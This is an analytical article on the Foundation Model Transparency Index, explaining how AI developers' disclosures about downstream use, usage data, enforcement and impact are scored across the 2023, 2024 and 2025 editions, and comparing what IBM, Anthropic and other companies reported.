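# Transparency indices and what AI developers disclose about downstream use

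## Downstream use and the indices that ask about it

A transparency index scores companies on how much they tell the public about some part of their business. The best known in artificial intelligence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which researchers at Stanford and partner universities have published three times since October 2023. They check each company that builds a large AI model against 100 yes-or-no questions. Many of the questions concern how the company made the model, while others concern what happens after its release: who uses it, for what work, in which countries, how much, and how often the company acts against people who break its rules.

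A company that leaves a question about downstream use unanswered may not know who its customers' customers are, or it may know and prefer not to say. Telling these two cases apart takes some knowledge of how a model gets from the company that built it to the person who uses it.

### How a model reaches its users

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. Training one takes immense amounts of data and computing power, while adapting it may take only typed instructions. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the paper that launched the Index, that this imbalance has produced a market in which a few companies build the prominent models and thousands of others build on them. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which by the autumn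 of 2023 powered a tutoring program at Khan Academy, a fraud detection tool at Stripe, an internal chatbot at Morgan Stanley and a project to preserve the Icelandic language.

The developer is the company that builds the model and offers it to others. A deployer is a business or public body, such as Khan Academy or Morgan Stanley, that puts the model into its own product or work. Downstream use is everything people do with the model after release. The term comes from the idea of a supply chain, in which data, chips and labour are upstream of the model and applications are downstream.

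AI models reach people by four main routes. These routes differ a good deal in how much the developer can see of the content of the exchange, the account behind it, the volume of use, the application that uses the model, and the end user.

The shortest route to the end user is a first-party product, a service that the developer runs itself, such as its own chatbot. The developer's systems handle every message, so in principle it can see the content, the account and the volume. It usually also knows something about the end user, if only an email address, but it has to guess from the text what the person does with the answer.

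Most deployers want a model that their own software can call, so the developer sells them access through an API, an interface that takes requests from the deployer's software and returns the model's responses. The developer can see the content of those requests, within whatever limits it has promised on storage and review, and it knows which account to bill and for how much. The developer has to infer what the application is, perhaps from the deployer's standing instructions to the model, and it knows about end users only from the text that passes through the API, unless the deployer supplies more.

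A cloud company can also resell the access. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, does this through a service called Bedrock, where AWS holds the customer's account and measures usage. Settings and contracts determine what the developer sees. Under one setting that AWS describes in *Data retention*, AWS writes no prompts or outputs to lasting storage and shares none with the developer. Another setting lets AWS keep the data and pass it to the developer, and customers must accept that setting to use certain models. Even then, the developer presumably has to identify the end application and the end user from the text or from whatever else AWS chooses to pass on.

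The sharing arrangement is recent and drew complaints. Securosis, in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, objected that regulated firms and European organisations had used Bedrock because developers never saw their data there. AWS may also run its own automated checks for breaches of its rules or the developer's, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Developers see the least about the use of open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Once the files are on someone else's machine, the developer sees none of the five things by default. A hosting site can count downloads, but a single download may serve a hobbyist for an afternoon or a hospital chain for years. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without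 a signal. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so the developer receives no requests to log.

One model is often distributed through several of these routes. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for download and also named Microsoft its preferred partner for offering the model through the Azure cloud, so what Meta can see of Llama 2's use depends on the route.

An invented case shows how the end use becomes hidden. A small software firm makes a scheduling tool for medical clinics. The tool runs on a model that the firm buys through a cloud company, with data retention switched off. One customer is a six-doctor clinic. A patient writes on its website that her chest has felt tight since Tuesday and asks to move Thursday's appointment to next week. The tool sends her message and the clinic's calendar to the cloud company, the model proposes a slot, and she accepts it.

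The patient knows that she dealt with her clinic but may not know that a model was involved. The clinic knows the name of the software firm, but perhaps not the cloud company or the developer behind it. The cloud company knows that the firm's account processed a certain amount of text that day, and may well list the firm under "software". The developer learns, at most, that its sales through that cloud company rose slightly. Although nobody has hidden anything, the developer could not report that its model helped decide when a woman with chest pain sees a doctor. The software firm is best placed to put the facts together, but the Index scores developers rather than deployers like this firm.

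If the firm had bought access through the developer's own API, the developer would have received the patient's message and held the firm's billing details, and could probably have worked out from a day's traffic that clinics were involved. If the firm had accepted data sharing at the cloud company, the developer could have received the message without the clinic's name attached. If the firm had run open weights on its own server, neither the developer nor any cloud company would have known anything about the use. So whether a developer can plausibly plead ignorance depends on the route. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view: open release may leave a developer unable to monitor use easily, while developers that sell through an API are better placed to collect the information.

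### Why outsiders want to know

Earlier work on AI transparency dealt mostly with training data and the models themselves. Bommasani and colleagues gave downstream matters a full share of the Index, partly because use is the most direct way AI affects society.

Dependence is probably the easiest to understand. A fault, price rise or government order that affects one developer also affects everyone who has built on its model, and outsiders would like to know in advance which sectors are exposed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, after the two clashed over military use of Claude. The department added that it would no longer rely on a single AI company. The two-thirds figure is public because the department posted it on X during the dispute. A hospital system or payments network in the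 same position might have no reason to disclose a similar figure.

Tracing harm goes in the opposite direction, from the injured person back up the chain. Suppose the patient's condition worsens during the extra week. If the cause is how the model weighs urgency, other clinics using other tools built on the same model may have the same problem, and somebody needs to be able to find them. Without a record of which applications run on which model, each case looks like an isolated problem.

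Bommasani and colleagues support the broader argument with examples from social media, where, they say, secrecy about moderation and data sharing contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. The comparison fits chatbots and APIs much better than open-weights models. A social network can look at the posts it hosts, but the developer of an open-weights model may be unable to see how people use it.

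Developers publish acceptable use policies, which set out what people may and may not do with a model, but outsiders cannot tell from a policy alone whether it is enforced. Counts of warnings, suspensions and bans, with the reasons for them, would help. Social media companies already publish such figures, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, drew on that practice for the Index's questions about enforcement. Enforcement also depends on how the model is distributed, since a developer can suspend an account on its own service but cannot suspend someone's use of a copy on their laptop.

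Usage figures are also needed to calculate a model's total environmental impact. Some companies publish the impact of an average exchange, but as Wan and colleagues point out, the total depends on how much people use the model, and most companies do not release that number.

Bommasani and colleagues list several arguments against disclosure. It can erode privacy and reveal commercial secrets, and companies can get credit for disclosing facts that are of no use to anyone. The privacy objection is strong for downstream use, because a developer can report only on what others let it see. The clinic has good reason to keep its patients' messages from the developer, and the Bedrock customers Securosis describes chose their supplier for the same kind of privacy.

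Still, most of what outsiders ask for is counts and categories, which companies can report without handing over a patient's words. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies distributing a model could tell its developer how people use it. In the invented case, the cloud company could ask its customers which sector they serve and pass on the totals to the developer. The software firm would have to fill in one more form, but no one would have to share the messages.

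### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index has the longest run of comparable material on downstream use and addresses the subject most directly. Other work in the field includes an audit of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, and *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores nine developers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose after a model's release.

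The Foundation Model Transparency Index was created by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), together with researchers at the MIT Media Lab and Princeton. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani of CRFM argued that companies in the field were becoming less transparent, and gave OpenAI as his example. A five-member board now advises the team. Its members include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

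Social scientists have long used this method, the composite index, which combines many small, checkable facts into one number, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does for countries. Here the facts concern each developer's flagship model and the practices that apply to it. Only public information counts, so a developer gets no credit for what it tells a regulator or a large customer in confidence.

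| Edition | Published | Companies scored | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October 2023 | 10 | The Index team, from public sources |
| 2024 | May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports they submitted |
| 2025 | December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies in their own reports; the Index team for the other six |

The list of companies has changed with each edition. Cohere and Inflection dropped out after 2023, and six others joined for 2024, including IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer. Microsoft declined to take part in 2025, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI appeared for the first time. Only AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three editions, so some of the change in the average between editions may reflect which companies were included.

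Wan and colleagues disclose that the people who run the Index have ties to the industry and its regulators. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, a company that hosts open models. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores. Bommasani helped write the European Union's code of practice for developers of AI models. These ties are relevant to readers but don't seem disqualifying, particularly as the team publishes its reasons alongside the scores.

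The 100 questions fall into three domains. The upstream domain covers the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. The model domain covers the model's properties, abilities and risks and, since 2025, how the developer releases it. The downstream domain covers use, the policies that govern use, and how the developer monitors it. Besides questions about who uses a model and how much, the downstream domain includes others about bug bounties and whistleblower protection, so a developer can earn a fair number of downstream points while telling the public nothing about downstream use. Developers disclose little about use itself. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI's announcement of the 2025 edition, lists how people use models and the resulting effect on society among the four topics on which the whole industry is opaque.

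## How the Index turns disclosure into points

A company's score depends mostly on how the team words its 100 questions and what it accepts as an answer. The scoring procedure also matters. In 2025, the average company gained almost ten points between the team's first and final scoring.

### From company to score

The team first selects developers of prominent models, aiming for some variety in type of business, type of model and country. For 2025 it excluded non-profit and academic developers, along with any company that had released no foundation model that year. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, up from 19 in 2024, but only half as many agreed to write a report as in the previous year. The team still scored some of those that didn't agree, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, because it considered them too significant to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and got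 no score, so a company could still stay out of the ranking by declining.

The team scores each company on one flagship model. In 2025 the companies that wrote reports selected their own flagships in consultation with the team, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. OpenAI's flagship that year was o3 and Anthropic's was Claude 4. Scoring a single model complicates questions about usage, because a company that runs several models behind one chatbot has to separate out the flagship's share of the traffic, or give a figure for the whole service and hope the scorers accept it. In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues also chose one main distribution channel per company for the downstream questions. They used the API rather than ChatGPT for OpenAI, and Microsoft's Azure cloud for Meta's Llama 2.

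The next step is to gather the answers. In 2023 the team searched for them using a fixed protocol. In 2024 the companies gathered the answers themselves, and their reports could include information they had not published before. On average, they made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025 the companies that took part had four weeks to write a report, with up to two more weeks on request. The team compiled the other six reports from websites, technical documents, research papers and regulatory filings.

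The team also used an AI agent, built on Claude 4, to search for the same information about those six companies. The agent did best on the downstream questions, finding extra material on 3 to 14 of them per company. Wan and colleagues think people do better upstream because the facts there tend to be in a few documents that need close reading, whereas the agent is good at gathering details from many pages. If downstream disclosures are that scattered, the people who searched without an agent in 2023 probably missed some, although the companies had a chance to point them out.

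Two members of the team then score every answer independently. In 2025 that meant 1,300 decisions, and the scorers disagreed on 138 of them. Their agreement rate of 89.4% was the highest so far, after 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. These rates somewhat overstate the scorers' consistency, because some agreement would occur by chance. Two people who awarded points at random, at the 2025 average of about 41 points in 100, would agree in 0.41² + 0.59², or about 52%, of cases, which is still well below 89.4%. When the scorers disagree, they discuss the case until they settle on a score and a written reason.

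Each company sees its provisional scores and can object. In 2023 all ten replied and eight contested some of their scores. In 2025 companies had a week for a first reply, and many went on to exchange long emails or hold online meetings with the team. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average of 40.69, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Companies with staff to spare for the exchange clearly have an advantage. So do companies that write their own reports, because on 22% of the downstream questions only they got a point.

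The team finally publishes a company report for each developer, with the answer, the score and the scorers' reason for every question.

### The questions of 2023 and 2024

The first two editions used the same 100 questions. Seven of these made up the impact subdomain, which dealt most directly with downstream use. The full criteria are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Could a developer score without the data? |
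|---|---|---|
| Monitoring mechanism | A specific method of tracking use on each distribution channel | Yes, by stating that it did not monitor a channel |
| Downstream applications | A meaningful estimate of how many applications depend on the model, with some account of what "depend" means | No |
| Affected market sectors | The fraction of applications in each part of the economy, even if vague or incomplete | No |
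| Affected individuals | A meaningful estimate of how many people the model affects, with a clear account of what "affected" means | No |
| Usage reports | Statistics on the model's impact on users, such as the main categories of harm, even if vague or incomplete | No |
| Geographic statistics | Figures on use by country, even if vague or incomplete | No |
| Redress mechanism | Any means for users to get redress for harm | Yes, by stating that it had none |

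The Index team was willing to accept rough answers, but its questions were broad. "Affected individuals" meant mainly the potential users of every application built on the model. This would include, for example, a patient using a clinic's scheduling tool. To count her, the developer would need a figure from the software firm that made the tool, and from every other firm like it. A developer without these figures could not earn the point, even if it openly said that it lacked them.

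Five questions in a separate subdomain covered usage policy: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the developer enforces the rules, whether it gives users a reason when it acts against them, and whether they can appeal. For the question on uses, a developer had to describe at least two of three categories: permitted, restricted and prohibited. For the one on enforcement, it had to explain how it identifies prohibited users and uses and what it does about them. Stating that it did not enforce its policy at all also met the enforcement requirement, but a single line reserving the right to close accounts did not.

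None of the five questions concerned the amount of enforcement. A developer could collect every point without revealing whether it had ever banned anyone.

### The 2025 questions

For 2025 the team rewrote most of the Index, keeping only 9 questions unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. The company reports, such as Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, print the new criteria along with a sample answer to each question. Seventeen questions cover use and the rules for it.

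| Indicator | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| **Usage data** | |
| Distribution channels with usage data | The top five channels from which the developer gets usage data |
| Amount of usage | Queries per month on each of the top five channels, to one significant figure |
| Classification of usage data | A dataset or sample, open to the public or to approved researchers, that sorts queries into categories |
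| Data retention and deletion policy | How long the developer keeps data, how it removes data from training on request, and how soon a deletion reaches the model |
| Geographic statistics | The same criterion as in 2023 |
| **Impact** | |
| Internal products and services | The developer's own top five products that use the model |
| External products and services | The top five products built by others, or a statement that the developer has no access to figures on them |
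| Users of internal products and services | Monthly active users of each of the developer's top five products, to one significant figure |
| Consumer/enterprise usage | The percentage split between individuals and organisations, by queries or revenue |
| Enterprise users | The five largest business customers, by queries or revenue, or a statement that the developer has no access to enterprise usage data |
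| Government use | The five largest government contracts by value, leaving out any whose existence the developer has agreed to keep secret |
| Benefits assessment | Any quantitative assessment of the model's benefits or potential benefits |
| **Acceptable use policy** | |
| Permitted and prohibited users | Who can and cannot use the model on the top five channels, or a statement that anyone can |
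| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | A rough description of at least two of the three categories, or a statement that no restrictions apply |
| Enforcement process | How the developer detects, reviews and responds to violations, or a statement that it does not |
| Enforcement frequency | Statistics on violations or on action taken, or a statement that the developer does not enforce the policy |
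| Regional policy variations | Differences between regions, with examples, or a statement that there are none |

The Index switched to "top-5" questions because companies had disclosed nothing on some topics in earlier editions. In 2023, impact was its lowest-scoring area. After talking to companies, Wan and colleagues decided to ask only about the largest items on each list. They were lenient about how a company ranked these items, since the aim was to learn which products and customers matter most. The team now asks what a model's applications are and who uses them, rather than asking how the model affects the economy, and leaves readers to work out the effects.

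Asking developers to name their five largest customers is probably a better bargaining position than asking how many people those customers serve. A developer that sells access directly knows its largest customers because it bills them, but it may not know how many people they serve. Outsiders could also use the list to see which big organisations depend on the model.

It is much less useful to anyone tracing a harm. A scheduling tool used by small clinics will never be among a large developer's top five external products, so the questions no longer cover the clinics' patients. The 2023 questions did, at least on paper. The questions on appeals and redress are also gone. The impact subdomain now includes a question about benefits but none about harms. The closest question to one about harms is in another subdomain and covers the developer's procedure for reporting misuse.

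The new question on enforcement frequency is a clear improvement, because a developer now has to publish some numbers or admit that it does not enforce its policy. But the developer can still choose which numbers to publish. A total of banned accounts satisfies the criterion, even without the reasons for the bans or the number of accounts reviewed.

The impact questions changed so much between 2024 and 2025 that a rise or fall in the impact score doesn't show a change in what companies disclose. Only one of the seven old questions, on geographic statistics, keeps its exact wording, and it now falls under usage data.

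### When the developer does not hold the information

Some of the 2023 questions required facts that a developer could get only from someone else. Wan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model on rented computers and needs the cloud company to tell it how much energy the computers used. Since 2025, under the rule on information not held, such a developer can get the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the party it depends on to provide it.

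For example, a developer that sells its model only through one cloud company would earn the "Amount of usage" point by reporting that customers sent about 50 million queries last month. The true number could be anywhere from 45 to 55 million, and a query could be a greeting or a 200-page contract, but readers would know roughly how much people use the model. If they also knew how much energy an average query uses, they could estimate the month's total energy use.

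If the developer answers that the number is proprietary, it scores zero, the same as if it had left the question blank. The refusal is slightly more informative, though, because it suggests that the number exists.

Suppose the developer instead answers, "We do not have this; our cloud partner does", and names the partner. The criterion for "Amount of usage" doesn't mention such an answer, but the general rule covers it, so the developer should get the point. Readers learn no more about the volume of use than they did from the refusal, but they do learn which company to ask.

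A developer earns the same point on the Index whether it gives a figure or says it doesn't know the figure. That may explain how Writer, which sells to businesses, got full marks for usage data even though no company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use that year. Wan and colleagues do report that Writer and IBM said they lacked key information from deployers.

The team also generally awards the point when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. A general appeal to confidentiality is not enough. Anthropic lost a point on payments for licensed data because, as the scorers at Stanford CRFM noted, it did not cite a specific contract as its reason for not disclosing them.

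There is a good case for the rule. Without it, a developer that cannot get information about its customers' customers scores zero, just like one that has the information and withholds it, and honest companies gain nothing by explaining that they can't get it. The answers could also show roughly who in the supply chain holds which information.

The scorers have to take the developer's word for what it knows, because they cannot inspect its databases or its contracts with cloud companies. Even a developer that truthfully says it lacks information may have chosen not to obtain it. It could ask its cloud partner for monthly totals or require them in the next contract, but it gets the point without doing either. It would also get the point by citing a confidentiality clause that it negotiated itself.

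The rule also fits some distribution routes better than others. A developer can hardly claim ignorance about queries to its own API, and if a cloud company resells the model, the developer can name that company. But when people run open weights on their own machines, quite possibly nobody has a total, in which case the developer has no one to name. The criteria for "External products and services" and "Enterprise users" avoid this problem because a developer only has to say that it has no access to the figures. The criteria for "Amount of usage" and "Geographic statistics" don't offer that option, so it isn't clear what an open-weights developer should write.

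### Objections to the scoring

A yes-or-no point is easy to check and hard to fudge, but it does not measure the quality of an answer. For "Benefits assessment", Anthropic earned the point with a case study of one customer, a network of schools in Africa. An economy-wide study would have earned the same. For "External products and services", Anthropic pointed to case studies of more than fifty businesses but got no point, because it had not ranked them or confirmed that they were the largest. By the wording of the criterion, it would have got the point for saying that it had no access to the figures, though a reader who wanted to know what people build with Claude would surely prefer the case studies.

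The scorers cannot tell whether an answer is true. They check that a usage figure has the right form and covers the right channels, so an invented figure would pass as easily as a real one.

Every question carries the same weight. A developer earns one point for stating that its acceptable use policy is the same in every country, and one point for disclosing the number of monthly queries on every major channel, which is far more useful and far more commercially sensitive. Of the seventeen questions in the 2025 table, about twelve concern actual use or enforcement, and the rest concern written policies. A developer could earn no points on those twelve and still score about 88 out of 100.

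The fullest criticism came within the Index's first month, from people who work on open models. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the Index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open-weights model that the Index scored in 2023, or belonged to institutions that had.

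Their main complaint about the downstream questions was that many make sense only for a hosted service. Hugging Face, which the Index team treated as BLOOM-Z's developer, offers the model for download, so it cannot know which sectors use the model or how many people it affects. They wrote that secretly monitoring downloaded copies would be a massive breach of trust and perhaps technically impossible. BLOOM-Z still lost the points for these questions. By their count, more than ten questions did not apply to BLOOM-Z or to any other model released for research under a permissive licence.

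This seems right for the five impact questions that offered no alternative to having the data. It is less convincing for monitoring and enforcement, where a developer could earn the point by stating that it did neither. The Index team made a similar argument in correspondence with the critics, saying it would award points to a developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell user data. Lambert and colleagues replied that researchers cannot be expected to foresee and disclaim everything someone might later criticise. That is a fair objection for a research group that has finished its project and moved on, but a one-line statement is a small request of a company with a legal department, and without it outsiders can only guess what the company does.

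The 2025 edition addressed some of these objections. The team now scores only companies, which makes the Index more openly what its critics said it was. The rule on information that developers do not hold addresses another complaint, that developers who rent computers may be unable to report energy use, although Wan and colleagues attribute this rule to their conversations with companies. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was an outside reviewer of the new questions.

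Lambert and colleagues also wanted the Index to show how much the scorers disagreed and how much scores changed after companies objected. Wan and colleagues report both as averages, but the ranking still has no error bars. In 2025, the scorers had 138 disagreements, an average of between ten and eleven per company. They resolved all of them, but other scorers might have resolved some differently, so a gap of two or three points between companies probably means little.

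Lastly, the critics worried about gaming. They predicted that companies would hire people to write something under every heading, and that large firms would win because they could afford to. The first prediction looks partly right. Wan and colleagues found that scores depended considerably on the effort companies put in, and that almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, followed the format of the samples. The second prediction looks less accurate, since Writer and AI21 Labs, both much smaller than Google or Amazon, came second and third.

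## What developers disclosed in each edition

The December 2025 edition of the Index is still the latest. Wan and colleagues' 2026 journal paper presents the same study, not a new round of scoring.

Companies averaged 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, while the top score rose from 54 to 85 to 95. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that developers became more transparent over a few months and then reversed most of that gain. But they disclosed very little about downstream use in 2023, and most still scored close to zero on it in 2025.

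In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found that companies averaged 11% on the seven impact questions, lower than in any other area, and 44% on usage policy. No company published figures on the market sectors, individuals or countries that its model affected. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team put the same 100 questions to 14 developers about six months later. According to Wan and colleagues, usage policy, but not impact, was one of the three areas where companies released the most new information in that edition.

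### The 2025 results

In 2025 companies scored highest in the downstream domain, averaging 17.8 of its 36 points (49%), compared with 46% in the model domain and 27% upstream. But most of their downstream points came from questions about rules and safeguards. Companies averaged 69% on acceptable use policies and 75% on downstream mitigations, which are protections a developer builds in or recommends to deployers to guard against misuse and attacks. They averaged 25% on usage data and 29% on impact.

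The table shows each company's points, worked out from the percentages in Wan and colleagues' score table.

| Company | Wrote its own report | Total (of 100) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Acceptable use policy (of 5) | Downstream mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Writer | Yes | 72 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 66 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
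| Anthropic | No | 46 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Google | Yes | 41 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Amazon | Yes | 39 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral | No | 18 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Midjourney | No | 14 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| xAI | No | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | 40.69 | 25% | 29% | 69% | 75% |

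The paper's text differs from these figures in places. One passage gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but the overall average is 40.69 only if they scored 46 and 31. Another passage gives IBM full marks in one of the two areas that concern use, but the scores in IBM's company report add up to four out of five in one area and six out of seven in the other.

The average company got 27% of the points on the 12 questions about usage data and impact, as low as its score in the upstream domain, where Wan and colleagues found the least transparency overall. It got about 61% of the other 24 downstream points, so a company's downstream total is a poor guide to how much it tells the public about use.

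The 27% average overstates what most companies disclosed, because IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned 27 of the 42 points awarded on these 12 questions. The other ten companies averaged 1.5 points, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI got none. The two Chinese companies may have scored zero partly because the team searched mainly in English, although a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searches.

On acceptable use policies, all 13 companies scored on the questions about who may use the model and what they may use it for, but they averaged 49% on the remaining three. Those three cover how the company enforces its rules, how often it does so and whether the rules differ by region. Meta scored on none of them.

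Wan and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is that a company launching a product needs terms and usage rules, and regulators expect them, but nothing similar pushes it to publish usage figures. They also argue that the differences between companies are mostly a matter of choice, because scores in nearly every part of the downstream domain run from 0 to 100%. This argument is convincing for policies, which any company can write down, but less so for use, where a company can also score by saying that it has no data.

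The three top companies all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers take on some of a model's risks, so they may want assurances about its training data, testing and safeguards before they buy. This could well explain why such companies do so much better on upstream questions. It doesn't really explain their scores on use, since a customer has little need to know who the developer's other customers are and may prefer that the developer not disclose them. Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, got one point out of 12.

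### Five questions about use

IBM and Anthropic tie on the five questions below. IBM has the highest total in the history of the Index, and Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in transparency about usage data.

| Question | IBM | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | 1 point: has no access to usage data | 0: the scorers found no information |
| Geographic statistics | 0: most use on its cloud platform is in the US, but it has no country figures for downloads | 1 point: shares for the top 30 countries |
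| Enterprise users | 0: has no access to usage data | 0: cannot disclose |
| Government use | 1 point: cannot share details without customers' consent | 0: cannot disclose |
| Enforcement frequency | 0: does not publish statistics | 1 point: counts of banned accounts and appeals |

Both of Anthropic's points rest on published numbers, and neither of IBM's does.

The first row helps to explain why IBM and Writer both have the point for "Amount of usage" in a year when no company gave detailed usage statistics. In the company report Stanford CRFM published, IBM says it has no access to external usage data for its Granite models through any channel. The scorers explain only that disclosing a lack of usage data suffices. Writer also said it lacked information from deployers, and probably got the point for the same reason.

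The rule on information a developer does not hold explains IBM's point only if read loosely. Under that rule, a developer is supposed to name the party it depends on for the information. IBM says its terms and conditions bar it from seeing usage data from watsonx.ai, a cloud platform for building with AI models. But IBM owns and operates watsonx.ai, so it is the party with the data, and the terms are its own. IBM may have good reasons for those terms, since business customers value privacy, but its situation is very different from that of a small developer that cannot get figures from a cloud company.

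Other answers in the same report suggest that IBM knows more than this one implies. When the team asked for its main distribution channels, IBM listed watsonx.ai and Replicate, a hosting service, as the top two by tokens consumed (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes). IBM could hardly have ranked them that way without a rough idea of the amounts. It also said that most watsonx.ai use was in the United States. Perhaps IBM has totals for billing but no detailed logs, which would make the answers consistent. But the question required only the number of monthly queries to one significant figure, which IBM could probably have estimated from a total.

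IBM earned four more points by saying that it lacked data on the channels that give it usage data, the classification of queries, external products, and the number of people who use its own products. Including the points for government use, IBM earned six points without giving any information about use. Without those six, it would have 89 points overall and still be far ahead of Writer, so lenient scoring does not explain its rank. But on the 12 questions about use, IBM would drop from ten points to four, behind Anthropic's five.

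Anthropic and IBM each got a point on the classification question for very different disclosures. Anthropic released data from studies that sort conversations with Claude by task, while IBM repeated a sentence it had already used twice, saying that it had no access to the data.

Meta, by contrast, got one point out of 12. Like IBM, it offers its flagship model as open weights and wrote its own report, so it had the same chance to say what it could not see. However, Meta would have had trouble claiming that it knew nothing about any downstream use, because it also runs its own products.

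The scorers were stricter with IBM on geography. IBM said where most watsonx.ai use takes place. It also said that people had downloaded Granite millions of times, but that it had no country-level figures from the download sites, and that much of its business runs on customers' own premises, where it cannot see detailed usage. The scorers gave no point because IBM had disclosed nothing about use elsewhere. This was arguably a close call, because the criterion accepts vague or incomplete figures.

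Anthropic scored on geography, having published the 30 countries with the largest shares of global use and the 20 with the highest use per person. Writer must have scored on geography as well, since it received every point for usage data. Google and Meta received no points for usage data, and OpenAI received only one, for its policy on keeping and deleting data.

The scorers were stricter on enterprise users, where a developer names its five largest business customers. IBM repeated that it had no access to usage data, which should have earned the point under the criterion's wording. The scorers refused it because IBM could have ranked its customers by revenue or contract value, and IBM says elsewhere in its report that it knows who its clients are. Their decision seems better than following the wording. If they had also considered what IBM could work out from its business records when scoring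 "Amount of usage", IBM might have lost that point too.

Anthropic answered the question about enterprise users by saying that it could not disclose the information. OpenAI cannot have scored there either, because Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic earned every point OpenAI did, except those for OpenAI's bug bounty and data retention policy. It follows that neither company scored on the amount of usage, its largest business customers, its government contracts, how many people use its products, or how usage divides between individuals and organisations.

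IBM got the point for government use and Anthropic did not, although IBM arguably told readers less. IBM noted that any government can use Granite without a contract and said that it could not share details of its government customers without their consent. The criterion makes an exception only for contracts whose very existence is secret, which is narrower than the reason IBM gave. Anthropic's Stanford CRFM report says that the company cannot disclose its contracts, but it links to announcements about access to Claude for all three branches of the US government and about an agreement with the British government.

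On enforcement frequency, Anthropic published the number of accounts it had banned, appeals it had received and bans it had reversed. IBM said it did not publish such statistics. Only Anthropic received all five points for its acceptable use policy, so each of the other 12 companies missed at least one question on enforcement or regional differences.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, more than half of it because the team scored a different set of companies. The team also scored newer models, replaced most of the questions, and wrote nearly half of the reports itself, so the fall doesn't measure only changes in the companies' openness.

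The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, based on the scores and changes that Wan and colleagues report. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged more than 60, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37, though Mistral's flagship model also changed from open-weights to closed. The other seven wrote their own reports both times, and their average fell only from 56 to about 54, even though the team had made some questions harder. Individual scores still changed a great deal. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

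The six companies scored in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for most of the gain since 2023, having risen 41 and 27 points. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

In 2024, 74% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Declining to report makes a company less open, and the average score of the companies that still report doesn't reflect that. The drop in participation is therefore probably better evidence of a decline in openness than the drop in scores is.

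Not writing its own report also lowers a company's score directly. The six companies whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25 points in 2025, against 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Companies that write a report can include facts that nobody outside could find, but they may also be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with six questions that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these questions, and the others averaged 3.5. The non-participants seem somewhat less open, but they scored only about a quarter lower on these questions, compared with more than half lower overall. The comparison is rough because it covers so few companies and questions, but it suggests that writing a report affects the score a good deal.

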